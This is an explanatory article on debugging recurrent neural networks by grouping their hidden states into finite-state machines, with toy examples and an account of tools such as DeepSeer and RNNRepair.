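# Debugging Recurrent Neural Networks by Grouping Their Hidden States

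## Recurrent networks, hidden states and what debugging them means

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or a year of daily rainfall. It takes in one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier items in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The network can use earlier items only through this list, so a developer who wants to know why a prediction went wrong has good reason to look there. But the numbers have no labels. One way to make sense of them is to group similar hidden states and draw the groups as a small diagram of states and arrows, which a developer can follow word by word. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a debugging tool based on this idea for networks that classify text.

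Recurrent networks once dominated language processing, but they have been displaced by transformers, which process all the items of a sequence at once and so make better use of parallel hardware (Dobson and Ragni, 2026, *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*). Operational river-flow forecasting still relies mainly on recurrent networks, according to *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026), although the paper's own transformer matched or beat the recurrent baselines. Layers with a fixed-size recurrent state also appear in recent large language models (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026, *Complex KDA*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 93 layers, of which 69 are of one such type, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

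### The update and the output

Write $x_t$ for the item at position $t$, coded as a vector, and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that item. The network starts from some fixed $h_0$, often all zeros, and applies one function over and over:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Because $F$ is the same at every step, one network can handle a sentence of five words or of five hundred. In the simplest design, the Elman network of 1990, the function is

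$$h_t = \phi(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Here $U$ and $W$ are matrices and $b$ is a vector, all learned from data, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. If the hidden state has 256 numbers, $U$ alone has 65,536 entries.

To classify a text, the network needs a further step. An output layer converts the hidden state into scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one for each of the $K$ possible labels. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

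$$P(\text{label } i) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_1) + \dots + \exp(s_K)}$$

For instance, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 88 and 12 per cent. The network predicts the label with the highest probability.

A sentence classifier ordinarily applies its output layer once, to the hidden state after the last word. A developer can also apply it to the hidden state after any earlier word. The result is an intermediate prediction, the label the network would give if the input stopped there. The earliest of these predictions may mean nothing if training scored only the final prediction, because the output layer was then trained on few hidden states like the one that follows a lone "the".

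Plain recurrent networks handle long inputs poorly. The effect of an early word on a later hidden state is multiplied once per step, so it shrinks or grows exponentially with distance, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. If each step keeps 80 per cent of an effect, about 1 per cent is left after twenty words. The training signal passes back through the same multiplications, which makes long-range connections hard to learn. Dobson and Ragni measured how strongly each input affected the final hidden state in an untrained plain network with 200 hidden numbers, run for 100 steps, and found that inputs from a few recent steps dominated.

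Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, introduced in 1997, add a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and control it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added, and an output gate sets how much of the cell state is passed to $h_t$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. When the forget gate is near 1, the old content stays almost unchanged. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two gates, update and reset, and no separate memory cell. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) notes that this makes it faster to train and run. Gates reduce the problem, but LSTMs still lose information over very long sequences.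 The choice of cell matters little for grouping hidden states, since every design produces a vector $h_t$ after each item.

### A network with one hidden number

A toy network makes all this concrete. Its hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and its update is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

where $v$ is $+1$ for "great", $-1$ for "dull" and 0 for every other word. This is an Elman network with $U = 1$, no $b$ and no nonlinearity. Let the output layer give the label "positive" a score of $h_t$ and the label "negative" a score of 0. Softmax then gives "positive" a probability of 73 per cent when $h_t = 1$, 50 per cent when $h_t = 0$ and 27 per cent when $h_t = -1$. Call the tie at 0 "undecided".

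Here is the network on two short reviews, "Great cast but dull, dull script" and "Not great".

| Review | Word | Hidden state | Intermediate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | great | 1 | positive |
| | cast | 1 | positive |
| | but | 1 | positive |
| | dull | 0 | undecided |
| | dull | −1 | negative |
| | script | −1 | negative |
| Second | not | 0 | undecided |
| | great | 1 | positive |

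The first result is right and the second is wrong. In the second review, the intermediate predictions turn positive at "great", but the cause of the error is one word earlier, where "not" leaves the hidden state unchanged. Giving "not" a value of its own would not fix this, because $v(\text{not})$ would have to be below $-1$ for "not great" to come out negative and above $+1$ for "not dull" to come out positive. The update can only add, so a developer would have to change $F$ itself to let "not" reverse the effect of the word that follows.

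### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a much simpler kind of sequence model. It has a finite set of states, is in exactly one of them at any moment, and moves between them according to a rule as it reads each input symbol. In a deterministic machine, the rule is a function $\delta(q, a)$ that gives one next state for each current state $q$ and symbol $a$. The machine also needs a start state and, if it is used for classification, a label for each state.

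Take three states, Negative, Neutral and Positive, with Neutral as the start and with these transitions:

| Current state | After "great" | After "dull" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Neutral | Negative | Negative |
| Neutral | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
| Positive | Positive | Neutral | Positive |

Given "Great cast but dull, dull script", the machine moves from Neutral to Positive, stays there for two words, then moves through Neutral to Negative and ends there. The table can be drawn as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each transition, so that a reader can trace a sentence by following the arrows.

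The machine is easy to read, but its memory is fixed. Once in Positive, it cannot record a second "great", whereas the toy network's hidden number rises to 2. Adding states would raise this limit but not remove it. No finite-state machine can check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long text match, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. Recurrent networks do not have this limit in theory. Under certain assumptions, even simple ones can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

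A probabilistic finite-state machine replaces the single next state with a probability for each possible next state, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "dull" takes the machine from Positive to Neutral with probability 0.7 and leaves it in Positive with probability 0.3, while everything else stays as in the table. If the machine starts in Positive and reads "dull" twice, it ends in Negative with probability 0.70, in Neutral with probability 0.21 and in Positive with probability 0.09. A discrete-time Markov chain is simpler because it ignores the input symbol, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

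### What counts as a bug

Programmers broadly agree on what a software bug is, but the word has several meanings for trained models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found it applied both to coding mistakes and to test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. They define a bug, following *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), as contamination in learning or prediction that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. The contamination may be in the training data, in the model (as when faulty code resets some of the weights), or in the input at the time of use (as when a classifier of film reviews receives reviews of kitchen equipment).

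Defects in the data are easy to produce on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs, with 94 per cent accuracy on test images. When they flipped the labels on a tenth of the training images, test accuracy was 88 per cent. In another run, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier could then tell skies from bamboo forests 97 per cent of the time with no animals in the images. It had learned the background, a spurious cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to it elsewhere. Text classifiers learn spurious cues too. In a widely used collection of newsgroup posts, some punctuation marks are more common in one topic than in others because of its writers' habits, and classifiers learn this pattern.

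Wang and colleagues illustrate several bugs with a fictional developer whose recurrent network classifies online comments as positive or negative in tone. Its training data has 92,062 positive comments and 7,938 negative ones. A model that always answered "positive" would score 92 per cent on that data, so the network's 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Strings such as "!!!" and "???" recur among the comments it gets wrong, which suggests that the network uses punctuation as a cue.

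One error in the scenario is peculiar to sequence models. A comment contains the insulting phrase "ugly head", and the intermediate prediction turns negative there. It returns to positive at the word "quarters", so the insult has no effect on the final label. The hidden state may have lost the insult, letting the output drift back to the more common label, or "quarters" may itself act as a spurious cue for "positive". The developer searches the training data, finds the word in 27 positive comments and one negative, and takes this as support for the second explanation, but also plans to try a network with better memory. The count is weak evidence because, with 92 per cent of all comments positive, 28 comments picked at random would include at least 27 positive ones about a third of the time.

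It matters which fault the network has, because a spurious cue calls for more balanced examples of one word, while lost memory calls for a different architecture. In the toy network, the two would be easy to tell apart from the hidden number. A spurious cue would push the number up at "quarters" but not at neutral words, while fading memory would pull it towards 0 at every step, whatever the word.

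### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for the model's prediction on one input, as the table of intermediate predictions for "Not great" does. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. A state diagram is a global explanation when its arrows summarise a whole training set.

Both kinds of explanation can miss bugs. Local explanations have to be read one example at a time, so a pattern that spans thousands of inputs, such as a reliance on punctuation, may look like an accident in any single case. Global explanations of a complex model leave out detail, so they can hide small faults. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point to a debugging system with only global explanations, which worked better on obvious bugs, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on subtler ones, such as a sentiment classifier's trouble with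 reviews of an unfamiliar type of product. Developers seem to want both kinds. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 197 machine-learning developers in which 61 per cent of responses mentioned the importance of global explanations and 65 per cent of respondents considered local ones important.

### Why a breakpoint is not enough

In ordinary software, a developer hunting a bug sets a breakpoint, which halts the program at a chosen line, and reads the variables. If `open_brackets` is 3 when it should be 2, the developer has nearly found the bug. Halting a recurrent network after the fifth word and printing its hidden state, $h_5$, is just as easy. But in the GRU networks that Wang and colleagues gave to the participants in their user study, $h_5$ consists of 256 decimal numbers. This is an ordinary size, also used by the LSTM baseline in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*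 (2026), which was adapted from Google's operational flood-forecasting system.

The 256 numbers in the hidden state have no names, because no programmer chose what each should stand for. A developer also cannot safely watch one number alone, because the output layer combines them all, so a rise in one may cancel a fall in another, and the next update mixes them again. The volume of numbers makes debugging harder still, since a twenty-word sentence produces 5,120 of them and a training set of 100,000 such sentences produces about half a billion.

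A hidden state also has no known correct value to check it against. The bracket counter's variable should be 2, but nobody knows what the 17th number of $h_5$ should be, and training the same network again from a different random start would give different numbers for much the same behaviour. Even a developer who found the faulty number would have no line of code to correct, and would usually have to change the training data or the architecture and train again. However, a developer can compare two hidden states from the same network by measuring the distance between them and looking at the words that led to each. Methods that group hidden states start from that comparison.

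## Reducing hidden states to a finite-state machine

In a recurrent network, as in an ordinary program, the current state and the next input together determine the next state. Wang and colleagues base DeepSeer on this similarity. They treat the network as a "stateful system" and sort its hidden states into a few dozen groups, called abstract states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the long-term goal as a compiler that would turn the "program" in a network's weights into a symbolic one, which engineers could check with their usual tools.

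Testers could instead unroll the network, writing out every time step as a separate layer, and treat it like a network without memory. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) reject this approach in *DeepCruiser* because the number of layers would change with the length of the input and the unrolled version ignores the internal states.

Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise) must organise its hidden states to match that machine (recounted in Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, 2026). The theorem does not cover a classifier of online comments, because nobody has shown that insulting comments form a regular language. For text, the method relies on the clustering hypothesis, which assumes that hidden states with the same meaning for the task lie close together in separate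 groups.

### From recorded vectors to counted transitions

The most literal state machine does not group hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a state for the hidden vector after each possible input sequence, records which state each symbol leads to, and labels each state by applying the output layer to it. The resulting machine matches the network exactly, but it may have as many states as there are input sequences. State abstraction maps each hidden state to an abstract state, making the machine readable but somewhat less accurate.

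The first step is to record the network's hidden states. DeepSeer runs the trained network over the whole training set and saves the hidden state after every word. The recordings can be enormous. Du and colleagues collected about 90 billion numbers from a fifth of the training data for DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recogniser.

Recording only $h_t$ is riskier for some networks than for others. Ginn and colleagues use only Elman networks because, they argue, gated cells retain more of the past than the current state shows. This concern is reasonable for an LSTM, whose next step also depends on the cell state $c_t$, so two identical hidden states can lead to different next states on the same word. It is less convincing for a GRU, which has no second state vector.

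The next step shortens the vectors with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the recorded hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on up to $k$ directions. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions, the shortened vector is

$$z = V^\top (h - \bar h)$$

DeepSeer reduces each hidden state from 256 numbers to 20. Grouping the states then takes less computation, but the reduction chooses directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, without using the output layer. A direction along which the states differ only slightly could still decide the label, and the reduction would discard it.

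A partition then assigns every $z$ to one of $n$ abstract states. The methods differ mainly in how they construct this partition.

Each abstract state also needs a label. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *RNNRepair*, apply the output layer to every hidden state in a group $q$ and compute a confidence score for each label $i$:

$$c_i(q) = \frac{\text{hidden states in } q \text{ with output } i}{\text{all hidden states in } q}$$

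Finally, the transitions come from counting. For an input symbol $a$,

$$P(q' \mid q, a) = \frac{\text{moves from } q \text{ to } q' \text{ on } a}{\text{all moves from } q \text{ on } a}$$

DeepCruiser keeps a separate set of transition probabilities for each input, which makes its model a Markov decision process. DeepStellar, a later system from the same group, ignores the input and counts transitions between states, which gives a discrete-time Markov chain.

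To explain a new sentence, a developer runs the network on it and maps each hidden state to its abstract state. The resulting sequence is called the trace. DeepSeer's abstraction algorithm returns only the principal components and the partition, so its traces come from the network's actual hidden states. The arrows summarise the moves seen in training, so a trace can take a route that they make look unlikely.

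### The toy network by hand

The network with one hidden number needs no shortening. Group its hidden states into Negative ($h < 0$), Neutral ($h = 0$) and Positive ($h > 0$), and record it on four reviews:

| Review | Hidden states, starting from 0 |
|---|---|
| "Great cast but dull, dull script" | 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 |
| "Great dull" | 1, 0 |
| "Great great dull" | 1, 2, 1 |
| "Dull great" | −1, 0 |

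The thirteen words give thirteen transitions. In the table below, the number in brackets is how often each one occurred.

| Current state | After "great" | After "dull" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Neutral (1) | not seen | Negative (1) |
| Neutral | Positive (3) | Negative (2) | not seen |
| Positive | Positive (1) | Neutral (2), Positive (1) | Positive (2) |

The entry for "dull" in Positive has two outcomes because the group contains both $h = 1$ and $h = 2$. A probabilistic machine can keep both, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but a deterministic machine must keep only one. Marzouk describes the common remedy, which is to keep the more frequent outcome, in this case Neutral. The machine then gets "great great dull" wrong because it ends undecided, while the network ends at $h = 1$ and outputs "positive".

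Ginn and colleagues try to repair such conflicts by splitting the state. If two outcomes for the same symbol both occur more often than a set minimum, they train a small classifier to separate the hidden states behind one outcome from those behind the other, and make each side a new state. They then recheck the states that lead into the old one, because arrows that used to point to the same state may now point to different halves. In the toy network, a split between $h = 1$ and $h = 2$ leaves no conflicts in the table for these four reviews.

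Two entries are empty because those combinations never occurred in the reviews. The machine can't produce an answer for a string that requires a missing arrow, so Ginn and colleagues also run their networks on artificial strings that resemble the training data.

Dropping the words turns the table into a Markov chain. Of the six transitions that start in Positive, four stay there and two go to Neutral. The chain keeps these proportions but no longer shows that "dull" caused both moves to Neutral, which is what a developer would most want to know.

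### Equal intervals on every hidden number

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose $N$ hidden values all lie between 0 and 1. They cut each value's range into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells, and treated each cell as a possible state of the finite-state machine.

The procedure finds transitions by exploring the cells rather than by counting them in data. It starts from the initial hidden state and tries every input symbol. When the network enters a new cell, that cell becomes a state, and the procedure continues from the first hidden vector that reached it. If the cell is already a state, the procedure only adds the transition. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. In a worked example with two hidden values, each divided into three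 intervals, the search visits six of the nine cells. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges states that give the same results for every further input, and the final machine accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

On the toy network, with its three groups as the cells, this search gives every entry one outcome. "Great" leads from $h = 0$ to $h = 1$, so $h = 1$ represents Positive from then on. A second "great" leads to $h = 2$, which is in a known cell, so the search stops there. From $h = 1$, "dull" leads to Neutral. The conflict in the counted table doesn't appear because the search never tries "dull" at $h = 2$. Examining only one hidden state per group can thus produce a deterministic diagram.

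Omlin and Giles extracted finite-state machines that were more accurate than the networks they came from. They trained networks with eight hidden units on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state machine. On random test strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks mislabelled 4.59 per cent on average, while the smallest extracted machines that fitted all the training strings mislabelled 0.02 per cent. A network's hidden states can drift over a long string until they cross into the wrong region, which can't happen in a finite-state machine. This is a success for someone who wants to recover the rule behind the data, but it is less useful to a developer hunting for errors, because the machine doesn't reproduce the mistakes that need explaining.

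Modern networks are too large for this method. Eight hidden numbers with three intervals each give 6,561 cells, and 256 hidden numbers with only two intervals each give about $10^{77}$. The search visits only part of the space, but *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) still concludes that the approach does not scale to networks with hundreds or thousands of hidden numbers. A large vocabulary adds more computation, because the search has to try every word in every state.

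### A grid on a few components

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar keep the equal intervals but apply them after principal component analysis. With $k$ components and $m$ intervals on each, the grid has $m^k$ cells. Du and colleagues reduced DeepSpeech's 2,048 hidden numbers to three components and counted the cells that the sampled training data reached:

| Intervals per component | Cells in the grid | Cells visited |
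|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 |

Even the coarsest of these models has far more states than anyone could follow in a diagram, but Du and colleagues wanted to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, much as software testers count the lines of code that their tests reach. They call the cells that training never visited the corner-case region and look there for defects. For a debugging tool, these cells are a problem, because a new sentence that lands in one has a state with no label, example words or arrows.

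The width of the cells also affects which inputs look alike. Du and colleagues made 10,000 slightly altered versions of 100 recordings, with changes meant to leave the words intelligible, and compared the states that each version and its original passed through. They scored each pair by dividing the number of states the two recordings shared by the number that either one visited. More than 90 per cent of the pairs scored at least 0.3 with ten intervals per component, but more than 85 per cent scored 0.1 or less with a hundred. A fine grid therefore detects small changes, but it also gives different traces to recordings that a listener would consider the same.

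No single number of components and intervals suits every network. In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, Du, Xie and colleagues used DeepStellar to detect adversarial inputs, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. They compared each input's states with those of normal inputs that had received the same answer. Their score is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. With three components and ten intervals, the detector scored 89 per cent on DeepSpeech and 90 per cent on one kind of attack against a network that reads handwritten digits. With eighty intervals, the score rose to 97 per cent on the digits but fell to exactly 50 per cent on speech, probably because the cells had become so small that even normal recordings of the same words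 no longer shared any.

### Gaussian mixtures

Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues let the data determine the shape of the groups. They fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the recorded vectors as if they came from $n$ overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the normal distribution in several dimensions, $\mu_j$ is the centre of cloud $j$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ gives its width and orientation. The weight $\pi_j$ is the cloud's share of the data, and the weights add up to 1. The fitting algorithm alternates between two calculations: how probable it is that each vector belongs to each cloud, and which centres, widths and weights best suit those probabilities. Once it has settled, the probability that $z$ belongs to cloud $j$ is

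$$P(j \mid z) = \frac{\pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{p(z)}$$

and the abstract state of $z$ is the cloud with the highest probability.

A cloud's width affects which points are likely to belong to it. Suppose two clouds on a line have equal weight, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The point 1.2 is closer to the second centre, but the second cloud is so narrow that the point belongs to the first with a probability of 95 per cent. K-means, a simpler method that assigns each point to the nearest centre, would choose the second. Ginn and colleagues use k-means and found no clear benefit from two other clustering algorithms.

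DeepSeer uses 20 components and 40 states. Wang and colleagues replaced the grid with a mixture because new hidden states can fall outside the grid's intervals and because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of components. With 20 components, even two intervals on each would make 1,048,576 cells. The mixture assigns every vector to one of 40 states, regardless of the number of components.

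The drawback of that last property is that a hidden state far from the training data is still assigned to an ordinary-looking machine state, whose label and example words may have nothing to do with it. A grid would at least have put it in an empty cell. A developer could detect the problem from the mixture, since $p(z)$ is very small for such a vector, but not from the trace alone.

### Choosing the number of states

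A machine with too few states groups together hidden states that behave differently, and one with too many is unreadable. Omlin and Giles increased $q$ from 2 and chose the first machine that classified every training string correctly. The smallest such machines misclassified 0.02 per cent of random 1,000-symbol strings, compared with 4.41 per cent for the larger machines that also fitted the training data. This rule only works if a small machine can classify the training data perfectly, which is unlikely for online comments.

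Xie and colleagues look at the outputs inside each group. They define the stability of a state as its largest confidence score,

$$\delta_q = \max_i c_i(q)$$

and average it over all states. Starting from one group, they add groups until the average reaches a chosen threshold. The toy network's thirteen recorded hidden states include seven positive, three undecided and three negative ones, so a single group has a stability of 7/13, or 0.54. The three groups used above each have a stability of 1, and the procedure would stop there at the latest.

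It would stop without resolving the conflict over "dull", because stability depends only on the current output. Marzouk describes a stricter test from automata theory, in which two prefixes are equivalent only if every possible continuation gives the same output for both. "Great" and "great great" have the same current output but fail this test. Unbalanced data makes the stability score even less informative. If 92 per cent of intermediate predictions are positive, a single group containing every hidden state scores 0.92.

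Wang and colleagues chose 40 states by trial. They measured prediction consistency, the share of inputs on which the abstracted model and the network give the same label, for different numbers of states. Consistency was lower with fewer than 40 states and changed little with more, so a larger diagram would have been harder to read without much gain. Another habit among k-means users, Marzouk reports, is to start with a generous number of groups and let minimisation merge the redundant ones.

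### From an error back to the training data

A trace can also show which training examples led to an error. For each abstract state $q$ and word $a$, Xie and colleagues store the set $I(q, a)$ of training examples in which the network read $a$ while in $q$. In the toy table, $I(\text{Positive}, \text{dull})$ contains three of the four reviews. The state separates different uses of a word, so a sentence about the point of a pencil need not be used to explain an error in a sentence where someone points at people.

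A very small set of matching training examples suggests that the network met a word in an unfamiliar context. One harmless comment that the network misclassified as negative began "Just noticed who gave that lulz". The first five words had 43, 11, 19, 5 and 89 matching training examples, but "lulz" had none, and the intermediate prediction turned negative at that word. Xie and colleagues repair such an error by inserting the word into training sentences with the correct label, at a point where the network is in the same abstract state, and then training the network again.

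They compared this with inserting the word into randomly chosen sentences. With 45 insertions, the guided method repaired 82 per cent of the selected errors on online comments, compared with 61 per cent for random insertion. On film reviews, the figures were 65 and 61 per cent with 45 insertions, and 52 and 22 per cent with 15. Much of the benefit seems to come from simply showing the network the word in positive sentences, and the abstract state seems to help most when there are few examples to add. The experiment left out negative texts that the network had classified as positive, because these errors seldom depend on a single word. The "quarters" error in Wang and colleagues' scenario is of this type.

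For errors that involve a whole input, Xie and colleagues compare complete traces. They describe each step by its abstract state, that state's confidence scores and the intermediate prediction, and look for the training examples with the most similar sequences. They tested this on an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits one row at a time. For a misclassified image, most of the similar training examples had the same label as the network's wrong prediction. To repair the error, they take the similar examples with the correct label, rotate or shift them to make new images, and keep those whose traces are closer to the failed image's trace than the trace of any similar example with the wrongly predicted label.

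Seven versions of the network, trained for different lengths of time, all failed on the same 23 images. Xie and colleagues added 161 selected images to the training set, trained 50 new models and counted how many of the 23 each one got right:

| Training set | Average number corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 5.7% |
| With 161 randomly chosen new images | 4.3 | 18.7% |
| With 161 images chosen by trace | 11.7 | 50.9% |

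The middle row shows that extra images alone do not explain the improvement. But the score covers only the 23 images the repair targeted, and on average nearly half of them remained wrong.

The abstract model also speeds up the analysis. In a related experiment, Xie and colleagues changed the labels of 30 per cent of the 7s in the training set to 1 and searched for the mislabelled images behind the resulting errors. Building the abstract model took 76 seconds, and analysing all the errors then took about one second. An established gradient-based method took 70 seconds for the analysis and found the harmful labels about equally well.

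*RNNRepair* also trains a simple linear classifier on traces alone to measure how much information they retain. Given only the identity of each abstract state, the classifier reached 80 per cent accuracy on digits and 63 per cent on comments. Given the confidence scores, it reached 97 and 89 per cent, close to the networks' own 98 and 92. Wang and colleagues cite the work as showing that abstracted states give the same prediction as the network on 97 per cent of test data, but the 97 per cent in *RNNRepair* is the classifier's accuracy against the true labels, not its agreement with the network.

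### Inputs without a finite alphabet

A transition table needs a column for every input symbol. With 40 states and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it would have 1.2 million entries, most of them empty. DeepStellar avoids this by leaving out the symbols. A complete table is impossible for a network that reads measurements, such as rainfall or temperature, because they can take infinitely many values.

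Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label the arrows with intervals instead. They divide the possible inputs into a few classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. They then arrange the recorded runs as a tree in which runs share a path for as long as their inputs fall into the same classes. If four runs begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, all four follow one arrow, labeled $[1.4, 3.39]$. Each node stores the smallest box containing all the hidden states recorded there, and it is an accepting state if the network accepted the input at that point.

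The tree is large, so the algorithm merges nodes. Two nodes qualify if both accept or both reject and if the centres $u$ and $v$ of their boxes point in nearly the same direction, which means that

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

is below a chosen threshold. This measure ignores length. In the toy network it would be 0 for $h = 1$ and $h = 2$, and the algorithm would merge them just as the hand-drawn groups did.

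Slimi and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s, and on seven counterparts that take real numbers as input. One of the new rules forbids three negative numbers in a row. In corrected results that replace those in the original workshop paper, the extracted machines had between one and four states and agreed with the networks on every test input. These are easy cases because most of the new rules depend only on whether each number is negative, so sorting the numbers into two classes turns these rules into the original ones. With real data, users would have to find suitable classes first. If two runs pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the classes are too coarse even to build the tree, and Slimi and colleagues advise starting again with finer ones.

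## DeepSeer: a debugging tool built on the state diagram

DeepSeer runs in a web browser and has three panels: the state diagram, a list of recurring patterns in the network's traces, and a table of the training and test texts. Clicking in one panel changes what appears in another, and users can enter any new sentence in a text box. Wang and colleagues have published the code with a trained classifier of online comments, and developers can also set up DeepSeer for their own networks.

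Wang and colleagues took DeepSeer's four design goals from earlier studies of model developers rather than from their own interviews. A developer should be able to see how the network behaves overall, see how it reached a particular prediction, find similar inputs, and find out what a set of inputs has in common. The goal of finding similar inputs comes partly from a study of two language-processing developers, who looked for errors by comparing predictions on similar sentences. The goal of finding common features comes from studies in which developers did this slowly by hand. At Facebook, for instance, they often grouped data by a shared characteristic and checked how a model handled each group.

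The state diagram serves the first goal, but Wang and colleagues expected some users to find it overwhelming. The pattern list gives those users another place to start.

### Reading the diagram

Each node in the diagram is one of the network's 40 abstract states. Its colour shows which label the network tends to predict there, and its size shows how many training texts passed through it. The width of an arrow shows how often the network made that move during training, regardless of the input word.

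Wang and colleagues demonstrate the tool with Alice, the fictional developer of the comment classifier. Her network is 95 per cent accurate on its training data but only 89 per cent accurate on test data, and she wants to know why. In her diagram, blue nodes stand for "positive" and red nodes for "negative". The red nodes are fewer and much smaller, so she can tell that positive comments dominate. She can't tell whether the network favours "positive" more strongly than its training data do, because mostly positive data would also make the blue nodes large.

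When Alice hovers over State 39, a red node, a tooltip shows counts of 39,948 for "negative" and 5,046 for "positive". Clicking the node opens a card of words and phrases that often accompany the state, including "stupid", "idiot" and "stupid and", and limits the table to texts that pass through State 39. Alice reads a few of these texts and concludes that the network has learned something meaningful about insults. Her conclusion about State 39 is reasonable but unsurprising, since almost any working classifier of hostile comments would react to "idiot".

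Wang and colleagues describe the tooltip's counts in two ways. In their account of the diagram, the tooltip counts the training texts that pass through a state and end with each label, but in Alice's scenario it counts intermediate predictions. The difference matters for a comment that turns negative halfway and ends positive, which is the kind of error Alice will look at later. The figures for State 39 fit only intermediate predictions. Her training set has 7,938 negative comments, and a network that gets 5 per cent of 100,000 comments wrong makes about 5,000 errors, so it can label at most about 13,000 comments negative at the end. The tooltip shows 39,948, about three times as many. A red node therefore marks a state where the network's intermediate prediction tends to be negative, and many of the comments that pass through it may still end up positive.

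The word lists also have to be read carefully, because DeepSeer attaches words to nodes, not to arrows. In the toy network, the Neutral state would list both "dull", which leads there from Positive, and "great", which leads there from Negative. The list looks contradictory unless the reader knows which state the network was in before each word. Longer phrases reduce this problem because they include some of the earlier words.

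### Searching the texts and stepping through one

Each row of the table shows one text, its trace, the network's prediction, the human label, and whether the prediction matches the label. Alice can sort and filter by any of these columns, and charts above the table show the distribution of labels and predictions in the remaining rows.

She can search by keyword or regular expression (a text pattern such as "three or more exclamation marks") to find texts with similar wording. She can also search by abstract state or by trace to find texts that the network processed in a similar way, even if they have no words in common. An ordinary text editor can do the first kind of search, but the second requires access to the hidden states. Clicking on a row draws that text's route through the diagram.

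To examine a single sentence, Alice enters it in the text box. DeepSeer runs the network on the sentence, displays the trace and colours each word by the network's intermediate prediction after reading it. It also limits the pattern list to patterns related to that sentence. In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, co-author Tianyi Zhang compares this to stepping through a program's source code. A developer can also delete or replace a word, run the sentence again and see whether the trace changes.

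### Influential patterns

DeepSeer computes two kinds of pattern. An influential pattern is a sequence of abstract states connected with a change in the intermediate prediction. DeepSeer finds these by cutting the trace of every training text at each point where the intermediate prediction flips. It then counts how often each piece occurs across the training set and lists the most frequent first. The list shows words that often occur with each sequence, since the state numbers would mean little to a reader.

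The toy network's first review, "Great cast but dull, dull script", has the trace Positive, Positive, Positive, Neutral, Negative, Negative. Cutting just before each flip gives three pieces:

| Piece of the trace | Words |
|---|---|
| Positive, Positive, Positive | great cast but |
| Neutral | dull |
| Negative, Negative | dull script |

A piece continues until the next flip, so "script" ends up in an influential pattern although it had no influence. A flip also shows only where the output changed, but the cause may be an earlier word, like the ignored "not" in "Not great".

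Alice's list contains patterns such as "more fake news" and "stupid enough to". She expands another, "hypocrisy". The network processes this word as three fragments ("hypo", "cri" and "sy"), which follow the states 13, 9, 9. Other phrases in the training data follow the same states: "suck it up" in 12 sentences, "ignorant of" in six and "suck and blow" in four. The network may treat all of these as the same sort of hostile remark, or 40 groups may be too few to keep them apart. The list looks the same in both cases. Repeating the abstraction with more states would give some indication, since phrases that the network treats alike should tend to stay together.

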